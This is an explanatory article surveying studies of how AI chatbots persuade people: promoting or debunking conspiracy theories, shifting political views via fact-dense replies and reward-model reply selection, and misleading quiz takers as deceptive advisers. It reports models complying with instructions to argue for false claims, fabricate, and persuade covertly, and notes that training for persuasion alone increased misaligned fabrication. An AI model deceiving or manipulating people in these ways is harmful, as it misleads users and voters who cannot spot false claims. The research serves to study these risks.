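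The truth advantage had no consistent direction across the other three models. Debunking lowered belief by 17.1 points with Claude, 18.5 with Grok and 25.3 with Gemini, which gives truth advantages of about −6, −2 and +9. All three changed people's beliefs more than GPT-4o had in both directions, possibly in part because they wrote about twice as much per conversation.

Claude's claims were false about half as often as Gemini's or Grok's, yet Claude raised belief in conspiracy theories at least as much as either. The comparison covers only three models, but it hints that a strong model can promote a conspiracy theory without relying mainly on fabrication.

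Training a model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't necessarily stop it from arguing for false claims, such as that the moon landings were staged. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly any request. Claude's record there differs from the 97% in the table because the topics differ.

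### Believing and posting

Without a constraint, average belief showed no consistent advantage for truth, but two other measures did. One was the number of very large changes of mind, of 40 points or more, which was higher for debunking. The researchers suggest that truth may have an advantage in the shifts that matter most.

The difference in what people were willing to share was larger. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it publicly. After debunking, the proportion of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would publish one against it rose by 22.2 points.

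Promoting conspiracy theories had much less effect. The share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by 8.8 points after conversations with Claude and 8.5 points after conversations with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 points after conversations with Gemini. It fell by 20.8 points after conversations with GPT-5.2, as expected, since that model mostly argued against the theory.

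In conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did. The researchers also report a ratio of 28 for the full sample, but much of that reflects GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories, so the threefold figure is the better guide to how people respond to arguments.

Changes in belief don't explain the gap. Even among people whose belief had not moved towards the chatbot's position at all, debunking affected posts more than arguing for the conspiracy theory did. The researchers think this is because most people don't want to share something false and expect others to think less of them if they do. Someone who hears a good case for a conspiracy theory may find it more likely and still not post about it, while a good case against it gives them a reason to drop a post they had planned.

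This resembles the penalty a liar faces if caught, as described in the theory of lying, except that here it falls on the listener who repeats the claim. It could slow the spread of false beliefs from person to person. The researchers also suggest that debunking may have an advantage where bots on both sides compete. That is less certain, because someone who runs a promoting bot doesn't need converts to write posts when the same LLM can write them under names with no reputation to lose. False beliefs can also do damage without being shared publicly, since people vote and decide about vaccines in private. The researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories, so they measured what people said they would share, not what they actually posted.

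### Corrections and ratings

Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the first chatbot's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation. It rebutted the false claims one by one. Afterwards, participants typically believed the theory less than at the start.

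A correction that simply reversed whatever came before it would work equally well for and against the truth. In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested for this by also giving corrections to people in the debunking group. The effect of debunking survived, which suggests that the corrections favoured truth.

They also came under ideal conditions. The participants had just finished the misleading conversation, the researchers had told them that the chatbot might have deceived them, and the corrector had access to what the chatbot had said. A person misled by a chatbot at home has none of these advantages, and a correction that arrives weeks later from a source without access to the conversation might do much less.

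People also didn't seem to notice when a chatbot was misleading them. The paper's abstract and discussion report that participants found the promoting chatbot more informative and more collaborative than the debunking one, and that their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. But one sentence in the results, which pools conversations from all four experiments where the models complied, gives the debunking chatbot the higher ratings, by 0.23 standard deviations. The most likely explanation is that this sentence has the two groups reversed, though adding the fourth experiment could also have changed the result. The higher ratings for the misleading chatbot are therefore less certain than the findings on belief.

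If these findings hold, they matter because people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, so trust helps both debunkers and manipulators. Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled three debunking experiments. The effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, though it was still nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. A misleading chatbot that leaves people more trusting of AI could therefore make the next chatbot more persuasive, whether it promotes conspiracy theories or debunks them.

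### Committed believers and breaking news

All the experiments that tested chatbots arguing both for and against conspiracy theories used people who were unsure, so the evidence on committed believers covers only debunking. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, GPT-5.2 talked to people who rated their theory at about 80 out of 100. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Nearly a quarter of those who began on the "true" side of the scale and had the full conversation ended on the "false" side. The average afterwards was still 66, so most people still leaned towards their theory.

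Chatbots have also reduced belief in conspiracy theories tied to prejudice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1,224 people who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, and belief fell substantially (*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*).

Nobody has run the matching test of how well a chatbot can promote a conspiracy theory to people who firmly reject it, or measured how far one can entrench people who already believe it. The paper reporting the two-sided experiments lists both as open questions. A manipulator might care more about keeping believers than about winning over doubters, and the existing truth advantage figures don't measure entrenchment.

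Debunkers have little evidence to use against conspiracy theories about new events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, a debunking conversation lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat. It also did better than a plain list of the known facts.

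After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the LLM relied less on evidence than it does with old theories. It put more emphasis on this uncertainty, asked open questions and pointed people to credible sources. That is sensible advice in the first week of a news story, but the researchers had told the model which way to move people before anyone could be confident of the facts. If one of the theories had turned out to be right, the same advice would have moved people away from the truth, at least for a while.

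Evidence that these effects last is mixed. When a second gunman threatened Trump two months later, people who had had the debunking conversations were about half as likely to think the truth would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the debunking conversations had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was about 3 points lower.

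### A constraint that the deployer can leave out

The truth constraint did not make debunking less effective, so an honest deployer has little reason to object to it, but a manipulator can leave it out of the prompt. The remaining safeguards are those the developer has built into the model, and a manipulator can choose which model to use. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 would have been a poor choice for a manipulator, but three other models of similar strength were available.

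Models that anyone can download are even less likely to refuse. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs* (Begmuratov), a five-week project from early 2026, found that four of them tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time across 100 test statements. The project measured how often the models tried, not whether they succeeded, and small open models may persuade fewer people than the leading ones. Even so, a deployer who runs a model on their own computers can change its training as well as its instructions, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

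DebunkBot, the public debunking tool that grew out of the 2024 study, has been used by teachers in lessons on critical thinking and now runs on Gemini, Carnegie Mellon University reports. In the fourth experiment, Gemini 3 Pro debunked better than Claude or Grok, but it also promoted conspiracy theories in 88% of the conversations where researchers asked it to. DebunkBot therefore favours truth largely because its makers gave it that aim.

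A developer who wants a chatbot to stay truthful without the deployer's help has to build this into training, and training for persuasion alone has the opposite effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for changing a listener's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, because honest and dishonest methods earned the same reward if they worked. Some of the fabrication was deliberate, but some came from factual mistakes, which telling the model to be truthful would not fix. Rewarding models for how they persuaded as well as how much, guiding them towards better strategies and starting from a stronger model improved both conduct and persuasiveness, even in smaller models.

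## Chatbots trained to persuade on political issues

Many conspiracy theories are either true or false, but most political disputes are about what a government should do, and facts alone can't settle them. Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive on political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, reports three experiments covering 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 different people.

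The participants were all British adults recruited through a paid survey site. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an LLM that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

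Talking to GPT-4o changed people's political views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion post-training on two open models, Llama-8B and the much larger Llama-405B. In one, they trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

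The other method used a reward model, a separate model that scores possible replies. The researchers had 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. They trained a version of GPT-4o on these to predict opinion change from the conversation up to any given point. Each turn then worked as follows:

1. The person sends a message.
2. The chatbot drafts at least 12 replies.
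3. The reward model predicts how persuasive each draft would be.
4. The person sees only the draft with the highest score.

This added 2.32 points to the Llama models' average effect of 7.3. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Llama-8B's effect rose from roughly 6 points to 9. The paper's headline figure of "as much as 51%" probably comes from that gain. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on a base of 9.8. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

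Because the score depends only on predicted opinion change, the method works for any position the deployer chooses.

Llama-8B can run on a laptop, so the researchers warn that people with few resources could build a very persuasive chatbot this way. The worry is fair, but a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of paid conversations chose Llama-8B's replies. A small group would need substitutes for both that model and its training data.

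Ordinary post-training by a developer can matter even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points.

### Facts worked better than personal details

The researchers also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by 8.3 points. A prompt to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more, and was the most effective of the eight. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views, both did worse than the basic prompt.

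Personalisation had little effect. The researchers tried putting a person's opinion and reasons into the prompt, and training the chatbot or the reward model on data that included age, party and ideology. On average this added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point. In these experiments, supplying facts that weren't tailored to the person persuaded people far more, although fears about AI persuasion often centre on messages built around a voter's psychological profile.

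To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in every conversation, a measure they call information density. Prompts that produced more claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the differences in persuasion that the researchers' changes had produced, and 75% among the leading commercial models.

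### What happened to accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 for accuracy. Its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did.

The information prompt lowered that share. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with that prompt and 78% with the others. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Changes to the models themselves had these effects:

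| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Newer post-training by OpenAI (GPT-4o) | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use fabricated information (Llama-405B) | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

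More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because greater knowledge helps with both. Accuracy fell when someone pushed a given model to be more persuasive.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot would be if a campaign combined the best model, prompt, training and personalisation. It would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average chatbot in the study. That is about 16 accurate and 7 inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about 5 and 1.

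### Falsehood as a by-product

In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the senior researchers, argues that a model asked for a huge number of facts will "run out of good ones" and start using worse ones. On this account, the demand for more claims causes both the extra persuasion and the extra errors. Rand rejects the conclusion that these chatbots persuaded people better because they lied more.

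Two results support him. When the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. And telling Llama-405B to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

The fabrication test is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. For a chatbot making ten claims per conversation, that is one extra false claim every four conversations, which is too small a difference to expect much effect. The comparison that holds the number of claims fixed is better evidence, though the researchers did not control which claims were false.

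The experiments randomly assigned models, prompts and training methods, so it is safe to say that the information prompt and the reward model made the chatbots more persuasive and less accurate. It is less safe to say that the number of claims was the reason, because that number was not assigned directly, and a prompt that asks for facts may also make a chatbot sound more expert or write at greater length. An experiment to separate these effects would have to vary the number of claims and the share of false ones independently.

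The results also do not show that true positions persuade better than false ones. Showing that would require positions that are true or false, and a view on rail ownership, for example, is neither. The experiments measured the accuracy of the supporting claims, not whether the conclusion was right.

### Slowing the chatbot down

A later study by some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing the explanation. It compared chatbots with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The chatbots still shifted people's views 4.6 points further.

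The debaters took a minute and a half to type each message of about 54 words, while the chatbots sent almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Persuasion fell by 4.2 points, which left the chatbots level with debaters who had by then received extra coaching against the AI.

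This shows that the volume of text matters, and it fits the idea that claims account for most of the persuasion, though not perfectly. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies that they made only about four or five afterward. The slowed chatbots made 12, so they should have kept some of their lead if the number of claims were all that mattered.

The later study also explains why inaccurate claims hurt a persuader so little. Listeners could hardly tell them apart from accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

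### Voters and candidates

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a companion study by Lin and colleagues, published in Nature at the same time as the 2025 experiments. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The researchers told the model to be respectful, stick to facts and tailor its arguments. After three rounds of messages, support for the candidate the model supported rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later.

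The effects were larger where opinions were probably less fixed. Science News reports that before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people about 10 points towards a candidate they had liked less. The shift was also 10 points or more on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. These points measure how warmly people felt about a candidate or proposal, and in the American experiment few people changed how they planned to vote.

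Supplying facts was again one of the best predictors of success among the 27 strategies the researchers identified. Most of the models' statements were accurate, but in every country and with every model, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

Vargiu and Nai take this as a sign that models' knowledge is uneven, so an instruction to be truthful doesn't produce equal accuracy on both sides. Rand's account suggests one possible reason, which is that a model runs out of accurate facts sooner when it has absorbed fewer in its candidate's favour. The models may also have picked up inaccurate claims from each side's politicians and supporters, or the sources used for fact-checking may lean one way. The finding shows that a voter who trusts both chatbots equally will be misled more often by one of them, even if neither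 deployer told its chatbot to lie. It isn't evidence about which candidate deserved to win.

### Getting voters into the conversation

All these experiments paid people to talk about politics. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (May 2025), estimated what persuasion would cost a campaign that also had to get people's attention. In their simulations, a chatbot cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But traditional methods were much easier to expand, according to the paper.

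The calculation has two parts, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows:

*cost per persuaded voter = cost of getting one person into a conversation ÷ share of people whom the conversation wins over*

If it costs $5 to get a voter to talk to a chatbot and the chatbot persuades 10% of the voters it talks to, each persuaded voter costs $50. A method that makes the chatbot 50% more persuasive raises the share to 15% and lowers the cost to about $33.

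The estimate by Chen and colleagues probably understates how persuasive chatbots can now be once a conversation starts. They instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability, much like the deep canvassing that did poorly in the larger experiments. Their chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements and typically wrote fewer than 300 words in an entire conversation, about as many as the chatbots in the 2026 study wrote in one message. A fact-heavy chatbot would probably persuade more people for the same money.

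Getting people into the conversation is harder to improve. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use in everyday life for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

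That single conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. This confirms, with newer models and a different team, that a chatbot can change political opinions substantially in one sitting. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much. Support changed by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

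Velez and colleagues stress that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the figure still reached only 60%. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the whole effect came from the 60% who saw a mention, it averaged about 0.057 standard deviations among them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks, at most one per relevant session, are much weaker than a sustained argument and give a chatbot no room to make many claims.

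The effects of open persuasion fade, too. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign would therefore benefit most from holding its conversations shortly before the vote, when there is little time to correct what its chatbot has said.

### A campaign that wants only votes

If a campaign adopts whatever persuades the most people per dollar, it will choose a model that produces many claims, prompt it for still more, and let a reward model pick the replies. The share of false claims will rise even if nobody on the staff decides to lie. The campaign won't see the problem in its persuasion figures, because listeners don't notice the false claims.

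Such a campaign could check its chatbot's claims and remove the false ones. The most persuasive chatbot made about 7 inaccurate claims per conversation. If each added the average 0.3 points and no accurate claim could replace it, removing them all would lose about 2 of the 15.9 points. The real loss could well differ, since a claim may add less when there are already twenty others, but this rough estimate suggests that a campaign with plenty of accurate things to say could keep most of the persuasive effect without the false claims.

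A campaign with a weaker factual case would lose more under a truth constraint, because it would have to drop more of its claims. In the conspiracy experiments, such a constraint weakened the case for the theories and left the case against them intact. Persuasion training without the constraint removes that disadvantage, because the chatbot uses inaccurate claims when it runs out of accurate ones, and listeners give both about the same weight.

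Whether a campaign accepts the loss of a couple of points depends on how much a false claim would hurt it, and in a private chat the harm is close to zero. Journalists can check a television advertisement because everyone sees the same one. A chatbot may make 20 or more claims to each voter, in different words each time, and only the campaign has the transcripts. Its errors could hurt the campaign only if opponents or regulators got access to those transcripts or tested the chatbot themselves.

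## AI advisers arguing for right and wrong answers

Political positions are mostly neither true nor false, so measuring any advantage of arguing for the truth requires questions with known answers. Jones and colleagues wrote 30 such questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One is about which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards, and the correct answer is forwards. In a trial run, people got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than guessing.

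In each of four experiments, participants answered all the questions (only 24 of them in the fourth) and said how confident they were. They then discussed five questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was an LLM, except in part of the fourth experiment. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie, but told participants only that it might not always be correct.

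The adviser established a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched to the adviser's answer.

### What people learned from the record

The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation. Another 128 students did the same task in Experiment 2 without being shown the answers. In both experiments, the last conversation was about a question the student was unsure of.

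Experiment 3 randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. The last conversation was harder for the adviser because it covered the question that the student had most confidently answered correctly. Every adviser therefore had to argue for a wrong answer, regardless of what it had argued for earlier. The table shows how many students the adviser persuaded in this conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
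|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (student unsure) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (student unsure) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (student sure and right) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (student sure and right) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people trusted the adviser with the good record much more than the one with the bad record. Without feedback, the gap between 38% and 48% was too small to distinguish from chance, so an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row did about as well as one that had been right four times. The researchers had registered all these comparisons between good and bad records in advance.

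Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. In Experiment 1, they rated the adviser that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them took its advice. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who expected the adviser to stay wrong could have picked the other one. People also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

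Earlier results were more encouraging. In experiments by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), which Jones and colleagues discuss, people learned without feedback how good an adviser was. They were guessing the years of historical events, and may have recognized a poor adviser by a wildly wrong date. A choice between two answers reveals less about the adviser, and an LLM can give a plausible explanation for either.

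Most people also trusted the LLM from the start, so a deceptive adviser doesn't need to earn trust first. In Experiment 4, where everyone got feedback, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it in the first conversation. After four right answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant rise on the planned test. After a mixed record it was 55%.

Feedback protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong, but it may make them more likely to believe one that gives, say, four honest answers and then lies when it matters. In Experiment 3, students began about 95% confident in a correct answer. An adviser with a perfect record talked 67% of them out of it when feedback had confirmed that record, and 38% when it hadn't.

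### Where the truth had an advantage

An adviser's record doesn't determine whether its current claim is true. The next table compares how often advisers persuaded people who disagreed with them when the advisers argued for the right answer and when they argued for the wrong one.

| Conversations | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Comparison registered in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
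| Experiment 1, last conversation | 76% | 82% | Yes (could be chance) |
| Experiments 1 and 2, first conversation | 84% | 57% | No |
| Experiment 3, earlier conversations without feedback | 81% | 48% | No |
| Experiment 3, bare hints without feedback | 25% | 32% | No |
| Experiment 4, LLM advisers, last conversation | 78% | 63% | Yes (just short of significance) |
| Experiment 4, human advisers, last conversation | 65% | 33% | Yes |

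The 33-point gap in Experiment 3 is the largest but hard to interpret, because the advisers arguing for right answers were always the ones with perfect records. People's trust in the adviser and the truth of the answer could both have contributed. The gap was small in the first conversation (65% against 59%) and then grew, as it would if people were gradually learning whom to trust. But the advisers that had always been wrong did no worse in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues conclude that people rejected some false answers without becoming more sceptical of the adviser.

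Experiment 4 is a better test because the researchers randomly varied whether the last claim was true. They recruited adults online and paired each with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another participant, who had to argue for an assigned answer. Across all advisers, arguing for the right answer clearly worked better.

The truth advantage was 32 points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.27), so the experiment is not firm evidence that AI weakens the truth advantage found in ordinary conversation. It does show an advantage for people, and probably a smaller one for GPT-5.

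People may find it hard to defend what they think is false. When human advisers argued for an answer different from their own, they succeeded 74% of the time if that answer was right and 26% if it was wrong. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 didn't have this difficulty and never abandoned its assigned position in 702 conversations, while human advisers abandoned theirs in 6.4% of conversations.

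GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments, was less consistent in defending its assigned answer. It abandoned that answer in 119 conversations, and in 118 of them the answer was wrong. Nearly half of these conversations involved one question: if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, when is the jar half full? The right answer is day 9. An adviser defending day 5 has to explain why the jar isn't full on day 6, and GPT-4.5 stopped defending that answer more than half the time.

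The sourdough question meets the theory's condition of provable evidence, since anyone can do the doubling. On other questions, advisers did better when they argued for the wrong answer. One was whether the repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, which it does. This is a small version of Alexander's epistemic trap, in which the easy argument leads to the wrong answer.

Conversation seems to matter too. In the hint condition of Experiment 3, people saw only a message naming one answer as correct. These hints persuaded far fewer people than conversations did, and true hints did no better than false ones. Perhaps people need to hear and question the reasons for a false answer before they can see its weaknesses.

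Another possible explanation for the LLM results is that a model argues better for the answer it would have given if asked neutrally, which was usually the right one. The advantage would then depend on the model's training, and it could reverse on subjects where the model is mistaken or its developer has biased it. The results for human advisers are somewhat reassuring, because those arguing for the truth did about as well if they had first got the question wrong as if they had got it right.

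### How sure the listener was

To find out when being right makes an adviser more persuasive, Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not explain the result. In 677 of these, a participant disagreed with an LLM. The LLM persuaded 81% of these participants when it was right and 71% when it was wrong, but the gap depended heavily on how confident the participants had been.

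Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the estimated persuasion rate was 83% for true claims and 82% for false ones. Among people who were 90% confident, the rates were 77% and 60%. The advantage for true claims therefore grew from about 1 point to 17, mostly because confident people who were right were much harder to mislead, while confident people who were wrong were only slightly harder to correct. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the results of Experiment 1, where people were unsure and truth had no advantage, and Experiment 4, where people were sure and truth had one.

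Confidence alone was a poor guide to the truth. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Knowledge that only some confident participants had, such as a reason why the right answer was right, probably helped them, because they could test the adviser's argument against it.

But people who reported more experience in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, which suggests that willingness to work through an argument also matters.

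Low confidence may also help explain why truth had no consistent advantage in the conspiracy experiments without a truth constraint. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited only people who were unsure about the conspiracy theory in question. Unsure people are also the most likely to ask a chatbot for advice.

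### Claude against paid human persuaders

The students in the first three experiments earned nothing for right answers, so they may not have tried very hard. Other researchers have tested misleading advice on people who had money at stake or compared it with advice from humans. An early example is the "web of lies" quiz, which Google used in 2024 to test its Gemini models. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that misleading advice cut people's accuracy by 10% when it came from the models and by 20% when it came from humans. Google DeepMind (2026) has since published further research on evaluating harmful manipulation.

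*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found that an LLM was better than human persuaders at misleading people. In an experiment with 1,242 people, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who tried to steer them to an assigned answer that was right on some questions and wrong on others. Human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

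| Quiz takers' partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong one. On the raw figures, its truth advantage is therefore about minus 3 points, compared with zero for the human persuaders. Someone advised by a Claude that was equally likely to be honest or deceptive would have averaged about 69%, slightly worse than with no adviser.

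These figures understate the advantage of honest advisers, who had fewer wrong answers to correct than deceptive advisers had right answers to overturn. Out of 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without advice, and Claude's honest arguments corrected about 12 of them, or 41%. Its deceptive arguments overturned about 15 of the 70 that would have been right, or 22%. By this measure, which is closer to the one Jones and colleagues used, honest arguments had an advantage of about 19 percentage points with Claude and 15 with human persuaders.

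This calculation is rough because it assumes that nobody moved away from the answer the adviser argued for. People who got a question wrong may also have been guessing, and guessers are easier to persuade. Still, it shows that the same experiment can make a tool look symmetric or truth-favouring, depending on the measure. The change in accuracy is the better measure of how much harm a deceptive adviser does, but the share of people who change their minds better indicates whether false arguments are less persuasive than true ones.

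A follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions gave similar results. Accuracy was 75.3% without advice, 83.6% with honest advice and 57.8% with deceptive advice.

Claude's tone may explain some of its success against humans. It used more words that express complete certainty, such as "absolutely", which can be used for false answers as well as true ones. This difference statistically accounted for part of its lead.

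Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the humans but lost about 1 point with each question, mainly when it argued for wrong answers. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Liu and colleagues think people were learning to distrust the AI. If those who resisted were just harder to persuade, a similar drop would be expected with human persuaders, and there was none.

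That seems to conflict with the finding that people don't learn without feedback. The quiz takers had ten conversations instead of five and were paid to be accurate, either of which could have made them more alert. The analysis of fading was also exploratory. Even if it is right, the decline was slow and would hardly affect a manipulator who needs only one conversation.

### Messages written to be true or false

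*Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. In four experiments with 4,607 people, messages meant to be truthful were more persuasive than messages meant to be false, and readers were more willing to share them.

*New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments. Two tested messages meant to persuade readers of a claim, and two tested messages meant to attract attention. In each pair, people wrote the messages in one experiment and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote them in the other. People and GPT-3.5 got the same three instructions: use information they believed to be true, use information they believed to be false, or write whatever they liked. Other participants then rated the messages.

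False messages often backfired and made readers believe the claim less. People who could write whatever they liked mostly stayed close to the truth. GPT-3.5's messages were more persuasive than people's, particularly when it had to be truthful.

These experiments varied whether the material in a message was true, while Jones and colleagues and Liu and colleagues varied whether the conclusion was true. The difference matters because a writer who has to rely on false information is worse off than a real liar, who can use every helpful fact and invent only what is missing. When LLMs in Jones and colleagues' experiments argued for a wrong answer, they made false statements in 94% of conversations, but they were also free to use true ones.

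Advisers in those conversations almost never paltered, meaning they almost never misled people without also saying something false, perhaps because they had permission to lie and no reason to be careful. Raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so the true rate is uncertain. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well an adviser could defend a wrong answer using only true statements.

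Whether people or AI wrote the messages explains less. Human advisers in Experiment 4 were poor at defending answers they thought were wrong, and a similar problem could have weakened the false messages that people wrote for Fay and colleagues. But truthful messages also did better than false ones when GPT-3.5 wrote both. GPT-3.5 is an older model, and when told to use false information, it may have produced crude falsehoods that a newer model would avoid. Nobody has repeated the experiments with a current model.

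Readers' ability to recognise falsehoods probably matters more. In Fay and colleagues' experiments, a message's persuasiveness depended mainly on how true it seemed. True messages therefore have an advantage when readers can spot a falsehood, as they evidently could when false messages backfired. That advantage disappears when a false explanation looks just as good, as it did to students who were unsure about the physics of balloons.

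Sharing depended less on truth. People passed on messages mainly because the messages evoked positive feelings and helped them connect with others. True messages did better on average, but a skilled writer could make a false one just as appealing.

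## Two AIs debating before a judge

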